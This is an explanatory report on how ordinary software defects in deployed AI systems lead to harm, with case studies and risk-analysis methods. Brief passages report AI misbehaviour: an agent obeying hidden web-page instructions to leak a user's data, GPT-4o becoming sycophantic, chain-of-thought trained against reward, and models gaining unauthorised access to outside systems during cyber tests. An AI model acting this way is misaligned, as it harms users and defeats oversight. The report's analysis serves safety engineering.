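# Anticipating Unforeseen Harms from Software Defects in Deployed AI Systems

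## What counts as a software defect in an AI system

A software defect in an AI system, also called a bug or fault, is a flaw in its code, data, configuration or training set-up that can make the system behave in ways its makers did not intend. Examples include a wrong sign in a formula, an out-of-date record in a database and a server running with the wrong options. AI systems can harm people through ordinary defects like these, as well as through misuse or dangerous abilities.

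The terms "fault" and "failure" come from dependability engineering, the study of how far people can justifiably rely on a computer system. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as an event in which the service a system delivers deviates from correct service, and traces failures back to faults. *A Survey on Failure Analysis and Fault Injection in AI Systems* (2024) applies this definition to AI, where a service fails when nobody can reach it and also when it returns text that is wrong in meaning.

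*Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems* (2019) calls the notion of a fault more complex in deep learning systems than in traditional software. In a traditional program, somebody wrote every rule, so a wrong output usually comes from a wrong line of code. A neural network learns its behaviour from training data, so it can give a wrong answer even when no line of code is wrong.

### An invented example

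A hypothetical pharmacy runs an assistant that answers patients' questions about refilling prescriptions. The assistant uses a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to generate text, and handles 50,000 conversations a day. Before the model answers, code called a parser extracts the dose from the patient's record. When the record is in one supplier's format, the parser drops the decimal point, so 1.5 mg becomes 15 mg. This happens in 1 in 20,000 conversations, an average of 2.5 a day. The language model itself works correctly. It receives 15 mg and repeats that dose in a fluent, polite sentence.

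### The layers of a deployed system

Researchers divide AI systems into layers in different ways. The 2024 survey has six: service, model, framework, toolkit, platform and infrastructure. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, study agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by using tools such as a web browser. They look for causes in the training data, the learning method, the standing instructions and the code around the model. A rough division is enough for tracing harm: data, training code, the model, serving software and hardware, configuration, and the surrounding application.

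An outdated record is a typical data defect. In February 2026 a US missile struck a girls' school in Minab, Iran, and killed 165 people. *When AI Fails, What Actually Failed?* (Santoro, 2026) recounts that a preliminary military investigation traced the strike to a Defense Intelligence Agency database that had wrongly labelled the school a military facility for at least a decade. Santoro calls this a failure of information rather than of the system, since a human analyst reading the same entry would have reached the same conclusion. He also distinguishes training data from the data a deployed system reads while it works. The Minab record was the second kind, so the remedy is better record-keeping, and retraining a model would not help.

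Defects in training code can be very small. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) describes a one-line error in TRL, a public library for reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a model produces outputs, receives scores and shifts towards what scored well. The outputs often come from a slightly older copy of the model. To correct for that, the method weights each token (a word or piece of a word) by the probability that the current model gives it, divided by the probability that the older copy gave it. In one step, the code used the average of this ratio over the whole sequence instead of each token's own ratio. If two tokens had ratios of 0.5 and 1.5, both would get 1, and the correction would vanish. The loss, the number that training is supposed to reduce, fell as usual while the updates to the model were wrong. A contributor found the error by comparing the code with the specification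 of another model, DeepSeek-V3.

The model is a large set of numerical parameters, so a defect in it can't be traced to a line of code. Developers sometimes edit parameters directly to change one behaviour, and Ezell and colleagues cite evidence that some of these edits lower performance on several benchmarks. *When Agents Fail* (2026), a study of bugs in agents, uses "model bug" for a simpler problem, a mismatch between model and task, such as when a user asks a chat model for an image.

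Serving software runs the trained model on many machines and distributes users' requests among them. *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (2025) classifies 929 bugs in this layer. One was a crash when loading a model whose parameters were compressed to save memory. Other serving defects leave the system running. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes how the company sent some requests for its Claude models to servers configured for much longer inputs. The error initially affected 0.8% of requests to one model. After a routine change to load balancing, it affected 16% in the worst hour.

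A configuration defect is a wrong setting in software that may otherwise be sound. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports a large one, which Anthropic disclosed in August 2026. The company runs classifiers, separate programs that block requests for help with biological weapons. A flag meant only for internal use turned off both the blocking and the logging on the platforms where outside contractors chat with its models and rate them. The gap lasted eleven months, during which roughly 50,000 people had access.

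The application is the code that carries text between the user and the model, such as the pharmacy's parser. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, also had a bug in this code. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, engineers tried to reduce costs by clearing the model's earlier reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Instead, the program cleared it again on every later turn. The model kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users complained that it was forgetful and repeated itself.

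These defects can look alike from outside, and a patient at the pharmacy would probably blame the language model. Bajaj points out that a model's wrong answer may come from a stale index, a provider's unannounced update or a missing check on the output, and that each needs a different repair. *Engineering Pitfalls in AI Coding Tools* (2026) therefore records each bug's symptom, root cause and location separately.

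### From defect to harm

A defect can sit in a system for years without doing anything. Avizienis and colleagues call a fault dormant until some input or condition activates it; that input or condition is the trigger. An active fault puts part of the system into a wrong state, and if the wrong state reaches the output there is a failure, an occasion on which the system behaves wrongly, whether or not anyone suffers. Harm is one step further on, and it depends on people and circumstances outside the system:

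defect → trigger → failure → harm

At the pharmacy, the defect is in the parser, and the trigger is a dose in the one supplier's format. The failure is an answer that gives the patient ten times the right dose. That answer creates a hazard, a state that can lead to harm in unfavourable circumstances. The result is a near miss if the patient notices that 15 mg is odd and telephones, and an incident if the patient takes the dose and falls ill, though laws and databases draw that line in different places. The figure of 2.5 a day is therefore a count of failures, and it does not show how many patients come to harm.

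The chain also runs between components. Avizienis and colleagues observe that one component's failure acts as a fault for the next. For example, a parser may pass wrong output to the model as input.

Anthropic's 2025 postmortem describes a real case in which a workaround for one bug hid another. In December 2024, engineers noticed that the model occasionally dropped the most probable next token on one type of chip, and they added the workaround. In August 2025 they rewrote the code and removed it, believing they had fixed the root cause. This exposed a bug in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip. A fast, approximate method of finding the most probable tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results. Only certain batch sizes (how many requests the chip handles together) and model configurations triggered the bug, so the same prompt could work on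 one request and fail on the next. Avizienis and colleagues use the term unintentional redundancy for a part of the system, like this workaround, that happens to stop an error it wasn't put there to stop.

People can break the chain at any link. The first three means in the table are theirs; the last row lies outside the software.

| Where the chain breaks | Means | At the pharmacy |
|---|---|---|
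| Before the defect exists | Fault prevention | All suppliers use one record format |
| Before a trigger arrives | Fault removal | A test on each supplier's records finds the bug, and an engineer repairs it |
| Between trigger and failure | Fault tolerance | A check holds back any dose outside the drug's usual range |
| Between failure and harm | Human safeguard | A pharmacist confirms the dose with the patient |

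They add fault forecasting, which means estimating how many faults remain and what those faults are likely to do. Forecasting does not itself prevent failures, but it helps people decide where to focus their effort.

A failure is much harder to stop before it does harm when nothing signals it. Bajaj defines detectability, δ, as 1 if at least one of the measurements in use on a system, such as error rate or response time, leaves the range it shows when the system is healthy, and 0 if none does. At the pharmacy δ is 0, because a wrong dose arrives as quickly and smoothly as a right one. When δ is 0, Bajaj calls the blindness incidental if some available measurement would have caught the failure but nobody had installed it, and structural if no available measurement could have caught it. The pharmacy's blindness is incidental, since a range check would catch many of the wrong doses. Bajaj classes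 the TRL error as structural, but the error was found by comparison with a written specification, so the classification holds only if such a comparison does not count as an available measurement.

### Misuse, misbehaviour and the blurred boundary

Misuse begins with a person who wants the harmful result. Avizienis and colleagues separate malicious faults from nonmalicious ones by their objective, but note that an attacker usually needs an existing weakness. Ezell and colleagues describe a web page with hidden instructions that cause an agent to send a user's private information to a third party. Whoever wrote the page is misusing the agent, and the missing check on what the agent reads is a defect.

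Such a defect can also exist without anyone exploiting it. After Anthropic found that its filters had been off for months, it used a model to screen what people had typed during that time. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts, all but 62 of which came from the company's own teams or from red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail so that its developers can fix the weakness. The Next Web reports that staff read the other 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful were potentially dual-use.

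Model misbehaviour is different because all the code may work as written. Anthropic defines a computation inside a model as misaligned if it could influence the output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the company's written principles for the model. The commentator thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, reads this definition as excluding honest mistakes and lack of information. On that reading, the pharmacy's assistant is not misaligned, because nothing in its input shows that the dose is wrong.

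Software defects are hard to separate from model misbehaviour when the problem involves the training signal, the score used during training to reinforce some outputs over others. Suppose developers reward answers that users rate highly, and users rate flattery highly. The code computes the ratings correctly, training raises them, and the model learns to flatter. An engineer could accurately call the reward a defect or the flattery misbehaviour. Something similar happened in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model overly agreeable. Ezell and colleagues quote the company's explanation that changes which had looked beneficial individually may have caused the problem in combination. They advise analysts to use whichever category points to a useful correction.

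Dependability engineering classes such cases as specification faults, which are wrong or incomplete statements of what the system should do. Avizienis and colleagues remark that people may recognise such a fault only by its consequences. Since the definition of a defect covers the training set-up, a badly chosen reward counts as a defect, and the flattery is the resulting failure.

Plain coding errors can produce misbehaviour too. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* discusses a technical error that exposed the chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes before it answers) to the reward in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. A model rewarded for its reasoning may learn to write reasoning that looks good, which makes that reasoning poorer evidence of what the model intends. Webull reported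 in August 2026 that a bug in the training data had caused Mythos 5 to learn some undesirable behaviours that it was only supposed to flag. Anthropic said it caught and fixed the problem during training.

Sometimes a system has both a software defect and a misbehaving model. Anthropic has assessed four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, three of which it found by searching roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests. thezvi notes that the internet access in those tests was unintended. Closing the connection would have prevented the intrusions without changing the models.

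### Weak development practices

Many defects enter a system or go unnoticed because of weak development practices. This term covers missing review, missing tests, undocumented changes and unclear ownership.

In a review, someone other than the author examines a change before it goes live. Teams that review code carefully may be less careful with a model's standing instructions, which are only a few lines of English. In April 2026 Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's standing instructions that limited final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. The tests it ran beforehand showed no loss. While investigating users' complaints, it ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop, and it removed the line four days after adding it. Anthropic now runs a broad suite of tests on every change to these instructions and has built tools that make the changes easier to review.

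Unannounced changes are a particular problem for a business that builds on another company's model. Bajaj lists the provider's silent update as a separate failure type, in which the outputs change even though the business has changed nothing. The pharmacy is exposed to such changes from its model supplier and from every supplier of records.

Unclear ownership is harder to see from outside. Redwood Research speculates that many groups at Anthropic were building training environments in parallel and that nobody was directly responsible for checking all of them for exposed reasoning. It suggests that inspecting 100 random samples would probably have caught the error. The error affected 8% of episodes, so the probability that 100 independent samples would all miss it is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 4,000. An earlier error of the same kind affected fewer than 0.01% of samples, so the same inspection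 would have had at most a 1% chance of finding it.

Good engineering practices do not catch every defect. The bug that kept clearing Claude Code's reasoning got past several human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated tests, and use by the company's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce, so engineers needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

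## Why defects are often easy to repair and hard to foresee

Once engineers have located a software defect, they can often fix it with a small change, such as correcting a sign, changing a setting or going back to last week's code. Yet competent people may have missed the same defect for weeks or years. Three well-documented cases illustrate the pattern: a training run at OpenAI in 2019, an algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care, and the servers behind Anthropic's Claude models in 2025.

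### A reversed sign in training

OpenAI trained GPT-2, an early language model, to continue passages from books in a positive and happy tone. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) describes the method. Human labellers read four continuations of a passage and chose the best. A separate reward model learned to predict their choices and gave each continuation a score, r. OpenAI then trained GPT-2 to write continuations that scored higher.

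Training for the score alone would make the text incoherent, so the researchers subtracted a penalty that grew as GPT-2 moved away from an ordinary language model. The penalty was a weight, β, times the KL divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities differs from another. The researchers trained GPT-2 to maximise r − β·KL, where r is the score, and adjusted β during training to bring the divergence to a chosen level.

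While reorganising their code, Ziegler and colleagues introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. Reversing the reward alone would usually produce gibberish, which anyone would notice. But the bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, and the resulting model wrote natural English while aiming for the lowest ratings. They don't give the algebra, but one explanation that fits is that the first reversal applied to a total that already included the penalty, so the second reversal restored the penalty's correct sign.

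| What training maximises | What the model learns to write |
|---|---|
| r − β·KL, as intended | Fluent, cheerful text |
| −r + β·KL, with the whole total reversed | Gibberish |
| −r − β·KL, with only the reward reversed | Fluent text that people rate as low as possible |

To keep sexually explicit text out, the instructions told labellers to rate it very low. The defect had made the lowest-rated text the model's target, so the model soon wrote only sexually explicit continuations, however innocent the opening passage.

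The researchers were asleep during the run and discovered the problem only after training had finished. No user received the output. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) suggests a safeguard from car manufacturing, Toyota's Andon cord, which lets a worker stop the production line. A similar mechanism would have let any labeller stop the training. This would have shortened the time between the first bad output and its discovery, though it would not have prevented the wrong sign. It would also have worked for any other defect that made the text obviously bad, even if nobody had predicted that defect.

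### An algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness

Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The programmes are expensive, so health systems use commercial software to decide who should get a place. By industry estimates, they apply tools of this type to about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared the scores from one widely used tool with the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital.

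*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) describes the purpose of such a score as identifying the patients who would benefit most from additional care. The software predicted the cost of each patient's care in the coming year. Cost has some merit as a substitute, because sicker patients generally receive more care and insurers keep exact figures. But care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year, on average, than care for White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues attribute this to obstacles including transport, competing demands from work and children, and distrust of a health system that has treated Black patients badly.

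Equally sick patients therefore received different scores. The hospital's health system automatically identified patients who scored above the 97th percentile for its programme. At that threshold, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients averaged 3.8.

The usual accuracy check, calibration, would not have exposed the problem. It tests whether people with the same score go on to have the same outcome. At the median score, care the following year cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. The software predicted cost about equally well for both groups, and it did not use race as an input. The researchers found the bias only when they compared scores with patients' health, which the developers had not designed the software to predict.

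Obermeyer and colleagues tested how much a different target would help by training new models in the same way to predict different outcomes. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost, and 26.7% when it predicted the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year. The chronic-conditions model was somewhat worse at finding expensive patients. Its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the cost model.

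They also ran a simulation on the original scores. It replaced healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it until the patients on either side were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the group above the threshold from 17.7% to 46.5%. That result is not directly comparable with the retrained models' 26.7% because the procedures differed, but the gap suggests that a new target may remove only part of the bias.

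Doctors did little to correct the scores. They made many of the enrolment decisions with the patients' records in front of them, and 19.2% of the patients enrolled were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and chance could easily account for the difference.

This case is weaker evidence that defects are hard to foresee. Researchers had known for at least two decades that American health care spends less on Black patients than on others with the same needs. Anyone who considered that fact and knew the software predicted cost could have foreseen the bias. But the industry treated cost as the normal target. The Society of Actuaries used it to judge the ten most widely used algorithms, so comparing products would not have revealed the problem.

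A targeted check could have required fairly little data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) presents a method called AEquity and reports that it can identify the least biased target from the records of 1,024 patients, 3% of those available. Someone still has to suspect that the target is biased and have other measures of health to compare it with.

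### The three Claude bugs of 2025

In August 2025 users began complaining that Claude's answers had become worse. Anthropic eventually traced the complaints to three bugs in its serving software: one that misrouted requests, a compiler bug that an old workaround had hidden, and a wrong setting on servers that used Google's TPU chips.

| Bug | Started | Effect | Reach | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
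| Misrouted requests | 5 August | Worse answers from servers set up for very long inputs | 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4 at first, 16% in the worst hour | New routing rules from 4 September |
| Wrong TPU setting | 25 August | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, and syntax errors in code | Some requests to Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 | Return to the old setting on 2 September |
| Compiler bug | 25 or 26 August | The most probable next token sometimes disappeared | Haiku 3.5, and possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | Return to the old code on 4 and 12 September, then an exact calculation |

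Anthropic published a share of requests only for the routing bug, and that figure understates how many people noticed. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during the period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Each person sends many messages, and the routing was "sticky", meaning that later messages in a conversation tended to go to the same server as the first, so some users had one bad answer after another while others saw nothing wrong. Misrouting also varied by cloud platform, peaking at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock and staying below 0.0004% of requests on Google's Vertex AI.

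The routing bug lasted 30 days before Anthropic began to deploy a repair. The early complaints looked like normal variation in user feedback, and the company did not open an investigation until late August. Its tests did not detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, about four questions in a 500-question test on the live service would have gone to the wrong servers, and four slightly worse answers are hard to distinguish from random variation.

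Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong, especially when users had not reported them. By the end of August all three bugs were active, with different symptoms on different platforms, and the reports did not point to a single cause. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, the day of a load-balancing change that sent more requests to the wrong servers. Staff did not immediately connect the two because the change was routine. Anthropic's series of status notices, *Model output quality* (2025), thanks users for detailed reports that helped engineers isolate the bugs.

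The wrong TPU setting was the simplest to repair. Engineers rolled back to the previous version and added a test for unexpected characters. The routing repair took another two weeks to reach every platform. The compiler bug was harder to understand because its behaviour changed with the operations before and after it, and even with whether debugging tools were on. Engineers never reproduced it on Sonnet 4, but they rolled back that model's code as a precaution. When they measured the exact calculation again, it was no longer too slow, so they switched to it despite a small loss of efficiency.

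Outside engineers disagreed about how much of this was unavoidable. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* quotes the programmer Mike Hearn, who was struck by the apparent lack of unit tests, which check small pieces of code in isolation. Philipp Schmid of Google DeepMind stressed how hard it is to get identical results from three kinds of hardware and wondered whether the flexibility was worth it. Hearn has a point, but a unit test would have caught the compiler bug only if it used one of the batch sizes and configurations that triggered it.

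### Why people miss defects

A defect with a rare trigger can easily go unnoticed in testing. At the hypothetical pharmacy, the missing decimal point appears in 1 conversation in 20,000, so a tester who tries a few hundred refills will probably see only correct doses. After release, with 50,000 conversations a day, the fault should appear about five times in the first two days. Arnold and Toner (2021), in *AI Accidents*, argue that as AI systems become more common and meet a wider range of conditions, even the rarest malfunctions are bound to occur.

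Combinations are difficult because there are too many to examine. A system with 20 components has 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. Most of them don't matter, but a reviewer can't always tell which ones do. Anthropic's engineers, for example, did not know that their old workaround was also hiding a fault in the compiler.

People notice a crash at once, but plausible output delays the discovery of a defect even when its trigger is common. The health-care software gave every patient a believable score, and no individual score revealed that the target was wrong. A doctor would have needed to compare many patients to see the pattern. The GPT-2 error is an exception because its output, though fluent, was obviously unacceptable to anyone who read it.

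Other defects come from requirements that nobody wrote down. Ziegler and colleagues also trained GPT-2 to summarise news articles and Reddit posts. They told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but said nothing about copying. The model learned to copy whole sentences, 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news. Labellers preferred the results to summaries written by people in 96% of the Reddit comparisons and 84% of the news ones.

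The researchers did not share that preference. They thought the human summaries were accurate and conveyed the overall message better. OpenAI suspects that labellers were working quickly and had adopted a simple rule of choosing summaries that copied the text. Copying did keep the model truthful. The researchers checked 30 summaries of each type and judged 26 of the Reddit summaries and 29 of the news summaries accurate. The model would therefore have passed a test based on the written instructions, which did not include the researchers' expectation that a summary should do more than copy.

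Finally, people may use a system in conditions that its testers did not try. Arnold and Toner give the example of an imaginary driverless taxi company. Its engineers teach the taxis to brake when they detect a face near the windscreen, and test this by stepping in front of moving cars. The cars stop every time, but the engineers do not test how they respond to pictures of faces. The company then installs the software across its fleet just as several cities cover their buses with advertisements showing a singer's face. The taxis brake whenever they approach a bus, causing thousands of collisions.

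### Hindsight bias

People who read about such a defect afterwards often wonder how anyone missed it. Arnold and Toner observe that even the Challenger disaster and the Chernobyl meltdown can seem predictable in retrospect. People who know how something turned out overestimate how predictable it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias.

In classic experiments from 1975, people who were told an outcome judged it more likely, whether or not it had happened. Being told the outcome also changed which facts they considered relevant (Fischhoff, 2003, *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of the original paper).

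*Hindsight bias* describes an experiment that it credits to Fischhoff and a colleague named Beyth. Students read an account of a conflict between the British and the Gurkhas in 1814, with four possible outcomes: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, and a stalemate with or without a peace settlement. Four groups were each told that a different outcome had happened, and a fifth group was told nothing about the outcome. All the students then estimated the probability they would have given each outcome in advance. Only one outcome could have happened, so at least three groups had false information. If each of the four groups still rated the outcome it was given as more likely, the cause could not be better knowledge of history.

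In two further experiments, participants who had been told the outcome overestimated what they would have known without being told, and what people who had not been told did know. They were largely unaware of the effect. AHRQ PSNet's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2005), a summary on a US government patient safety site, uses Fischhoff's term "creeping determinism" for the tendency to see a reported outcome as relatively inevitable.

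Attempts to repeat the 1975 experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one success and two failures. The successful attempt, *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (2021), repeated Fischhoff's second experiment with 890 participants. Seda and colleagues (2025) concluded from their attempt that the original experiment had low replicability. Researchers have found hindsight bias in many other settings over the past fifty years, so the doubts concern these experiments more than the general effect.

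Hindsight changes which facts seem relevant, and this matters especially for software. Someone who reads Anthropic's postmortem knows that the load-balancing change of 29 August was important, but an engineer that day had no reason to single it out from other routine changes. Hindsight bias can lead managers to blame that engineer unfairly and make them too confident that they will recognise the next defect in time.

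Some defects may have been foreseeable despite hindsight bias. The spending gap between Black and White patients, for example, was public knowledge before anyone examined the health-care software. One way to judge foreseeability more fairly is to give engineers only the information available before the failure, as with Fischhoff's fifth group, and ask them what they would check. If few of them mention the part that failed, the original team's oversight is easier to excuse.

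### Normal accidents and high reliability

Researchers who study industrial accidents have long disagreed about how much foresight can improve. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents are inevitable in certain systems, even when everyone is careful. He developed the idea from the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979.

Perrow's argument depends on two properties of a system, complexity and tight coupling. In a complex system, components affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators can't readily see, so small failures can combine unexpectedly. When the system is also tightly coupled, each step follows quickly from the last with little slack, and the effects spread before anyone understands them. Perrow called such accidents normal because they follow from the structure of the system, not because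 they are frequent. He was sceptical of extra safety devices because they add parts and therefore new interactions. He thought the risks of nuclear weapons and nuclear power were high enough to justify giving them up.

A group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, started instead from the observation that some organisations run dangerous and complicated operations for years with very few serious accidents. The group called these high-reliability organisations, and studied air traffic control, electricity supply and American aircraft carriers. It attributed their record to constant training, people who check one another's work, close attention to small errors, and a willingness to let whoever is nearest to a problem act on it. On a carrier, even the most junior sailor on deck can suspend flight operations. The Andon cord that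 OpenAI wanted for its labellers follows the same principle.

Perrow's supporters reply that a good record may partly reflect luck. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested both views against the history of American nuclear weapons. He found a series of close calls in an organisation with an excellent reputation, and judged that Perrow's theory explained them better. But a prediction that an accident will eventually happen is very hard to refute, because any safe period can count as the time before the accident.

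Each view explains part of the AI cases. Anthropic's workaround is a good example of the interactions Perrow described. But software engineers can often loosen the coupling by restoring an earlier version of a program, which the operators of a damaged reactor cannot do.

Ziegler and colleagues proposed a similar change to their training process. Their system collected ratings, trained the reward model and adjusted GPT-2 at the same time, so a bug in any of these tasks could break the whole run. They recommended working in batches instead, by collecting ratings, training the reward model on them, and then holding it fixed while adjusting GPT-2. Engineers could then examine each stage before starting the next.

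The health-care algorithm fits neither theory well. Its failure did not involve a surprising interaction or a rapid chain of events. A culture of reporting errors would not have been enough either, because the people who used the software did not regard predicting cost as an error.

### Incidents in Microsoft's AI services

Famous cases may be unrepresentative, because writers tend to choose defects that make a good story. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) covers a broader range of incidents, recorded at Microsoft from June 2020 to February 2024 in services that provide generative AI, meaning models that produce text or images. An "incident" here is a service problem that a person or an automatic monitor recorded in the company's tracking system, whether or not it harmed anyone.

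The general comparison covers hundreds of thousands of AI incidents and an equal number from other cloud services. To study causes and remedies, the researchers read a smaller set of high-severity incidents that had detailed explanations. Microsoft did not allow them to publish the actual counts. Two researchers classified each case independently and agreed closely, but they kept the best of several rounds, so the agreement scores are probably too high.

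Of the serious incidents, 49.8% involved degraded performance, such as slow or failing requests, and 35.7% were failures to deploy a model or other resource. The remaining 14.5% were invalid outputs, where the service appeared to work but returned poor text or its content filter malfunctioned.

| Root cause | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | 27.2% | A worn-out chip produces gibberish |
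| Configuration | 24.5% | Engineers set up too few copies of a model |
| Code bug | 21.5% | A program ignores an error and leaves an invalid model in service |
| External usage | 14.1% | A customer's badly formed queries overload a processor |
| Operation error | 12.7% | An operator uses expired credentials |

Most of these causes are ordinary. Replacing an expired password or adding a missing check on a file's format requires no new science. The hard part is noticing the problem and finding its cause, and the AI services did worse at this than the others.

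| Measure | AI services | Other services |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents reported by people | 38.3% | 13.7% |
| False alarms from monitors | 11.0% | 3.8% |
| Different monitors per 100 incidents they reported | 25.9 | 74.4 |
| Average time to mitigate, in undisclosed units | 1.12 | 0.65 |

A monitor is a program that raises an alarm when a measurement passes a limit. One of Microsoft's monitors raised an alarm if more than 4% of calls failed within an hour. A monitor like that would miss the pharmacy's wrong doses, because they appear in only 0.005% of conversations and the software records each of those conversations as a success. Chen and colleagues describe several ways to detect invalid output automatically, such as asking a model to judge its own answer or comparing several answers to the same question, but they consider none of them both cheap and fully effective.

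Part of the difference between the services may come from their age. When the study was done, 45.9% of the AI services were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors were adapted from tools for other kinds of software. The gap may therefore narrow as the services mature. The data end in early 2024 and come from one company, so the percentages may not describe other providers or newer systems.

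### Quick relief and slow diagnosis

The Microsoft figures also complicate the idea that defects are easy to repair. Mitigation means ending the disruption, and engineers can often do that without removing the defect. In the serious AI incidents, the remedies were as follows:

| How the disruption ended | Share |
|---|---|
| Improvised measures, such as limiting one user's requests | 22.4% |
| The service recovered on its own | 19.7% |
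| Rollback | 15.2% |
| Configuration change | 13.0% |
| Infrastructure repair, such as a restart or more machines | 12.1% |
| Action by a customer or partner | 10.0% |
| Code fix | 7.6% |

Code bugs caused 21.5% of these incidents, but code fixes ended only 7.6%. Even if every code fix was for an incident caused by a bug, about 65% of the incidents caused by bugs ended in some other way. In those cases, the defect may have remained in the code, at least for a time. Chen and colleagues explain that on-call engineers are under pressure to restore the service and that a code change takes time to design, test and release.

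AI incidents took 72% longer to mitigate than other incidents on average, and they took longer in every category of remedy. One passage of the study gives the ratio as 1.83, which does not match the study's own averages. Microsoft withheld the unit of time, so nobody outside the company can tell whether a typical incident took an hour or a day to mitigate.

Diagnosis is slow partly because one symptom can have many causes. Worn-out chips produced gibberish in one of Microsoft's incidents, and a wrong setting produced it in one of Anthropic's. An engineer who sees only the gibberish has to consider both causes, along with bugs in the code and misuse by the customer. Written troubleshooting guides and monitors that attached diagnostic information to the alarm shortened the process at Microsoft. When an alarm listed an expired key, engineers could identify the cause immediately.

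A defect may seem easy to repair only in hindsight. A one-line correction looks trivial to someone who already knows which line to change, but finding that line was part of the repair. Some defects require more than a small correction even after they are found. To replace cost with illness in the health-care software, developers need medical data that insurance claims may lack, and they must decide which measure of health to use. Problems can also recur when engineers correct one instance and leave the cause in place.

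Repairing a defect also doesn't undo the harm it has already caused. A better target would help future patients, but it would not give earlier ones the care they missed. At the pharmacy, an engineer could restore the decimal point in a few minutes, but if the bug had been active for 30 days, about 75 conversations would already have contained a wrong dose. The pharmacy would have to find and contact those patients, which it could do only if it had kept the records.

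The evidence on foresight is also biased. When a reviewer spots a wrong sign before release, the team corrects it and rarely publishes anything. Postmortems describe the defects that got through, so they can show how people missed a defect, but not what proportion of defects people miss.

People can sometimes prevent harm without predicting the particular defect. Staff at the pharmacy can ask what would happen if a patient received ten times the right dose, even if they never imagine a parser that drops decimal points. A range check on doses would help whether the error came from the parser, the supplier's records or the language model.

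## Listing possible harms before release

Before releasing a system, its makers can work out on paper how it might fail and who might get hurt. Engineers began doing this for military technology in the 1940s and later did the same for passenger planes and nuclear plants. They go through a design step by step, so the result depends less on what they happen to think of.

The team starts by writing down what the system is for, who will use it and what counts as part of it. At the pharmacy, the team must decide whether to include the suppliers' records. If it leaves them out, their formats may go unchecked. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) recommends keeping a risk register, a list of the risks found that also records the assumptions behind them, the methods used and any later changes.

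A hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, is a quick way to start listing harms. The team applies guidewords such as "no", "more" and "less" to each quantity in the design. For the dose in the assistant's answer, these give a missing dose, one that is too high and one that is too low. A pharmacist could write down "the assistant states too high a dose" within minutes, without knowing that the parser exists. The guidewords don't show how likely this error is or where its cause might be.

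### Failure mode and effects analysis

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) breaks a system or process into its parts or steps and considers how each could fail. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the ML Model*, describe the usual procedure. The team lists each function, the ways it could go wrong (its failure modes), the effect and cause of each, and the controls that might reveal it. It then scores each failure mode from 1 to 10 on three scales:

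- Severity: 10 is the most serious effect.
- Occurrence: 10 is the most likely.
- Detection: 10 means that the controls are least likely to reveal the failure.

The product of the three scores is the risk priority number:

risk priority number = severity × occurrence × detection

The team deals with the highest numbers first. Here are two possible rows for the pharmacy, with invented scores:

| | Wrong dose | Wrong opening hours |
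|---|---|---|
| Function | Read the dose from the record | Tell the patient when to collect |
| Failure mode | Dose is too high | Hours are out of date |
| Effect | Patient takes a fatal overdose | Patient makes a wasted journey |
| Cause | Parser misreads the record | Nobody updated the list of hours |
| Control | Patient notices and telephones | Patient complains |
| Severity | 9 | 3 |
| Occurrence | 2 | 7 |
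| Detection | 9 | 8 |
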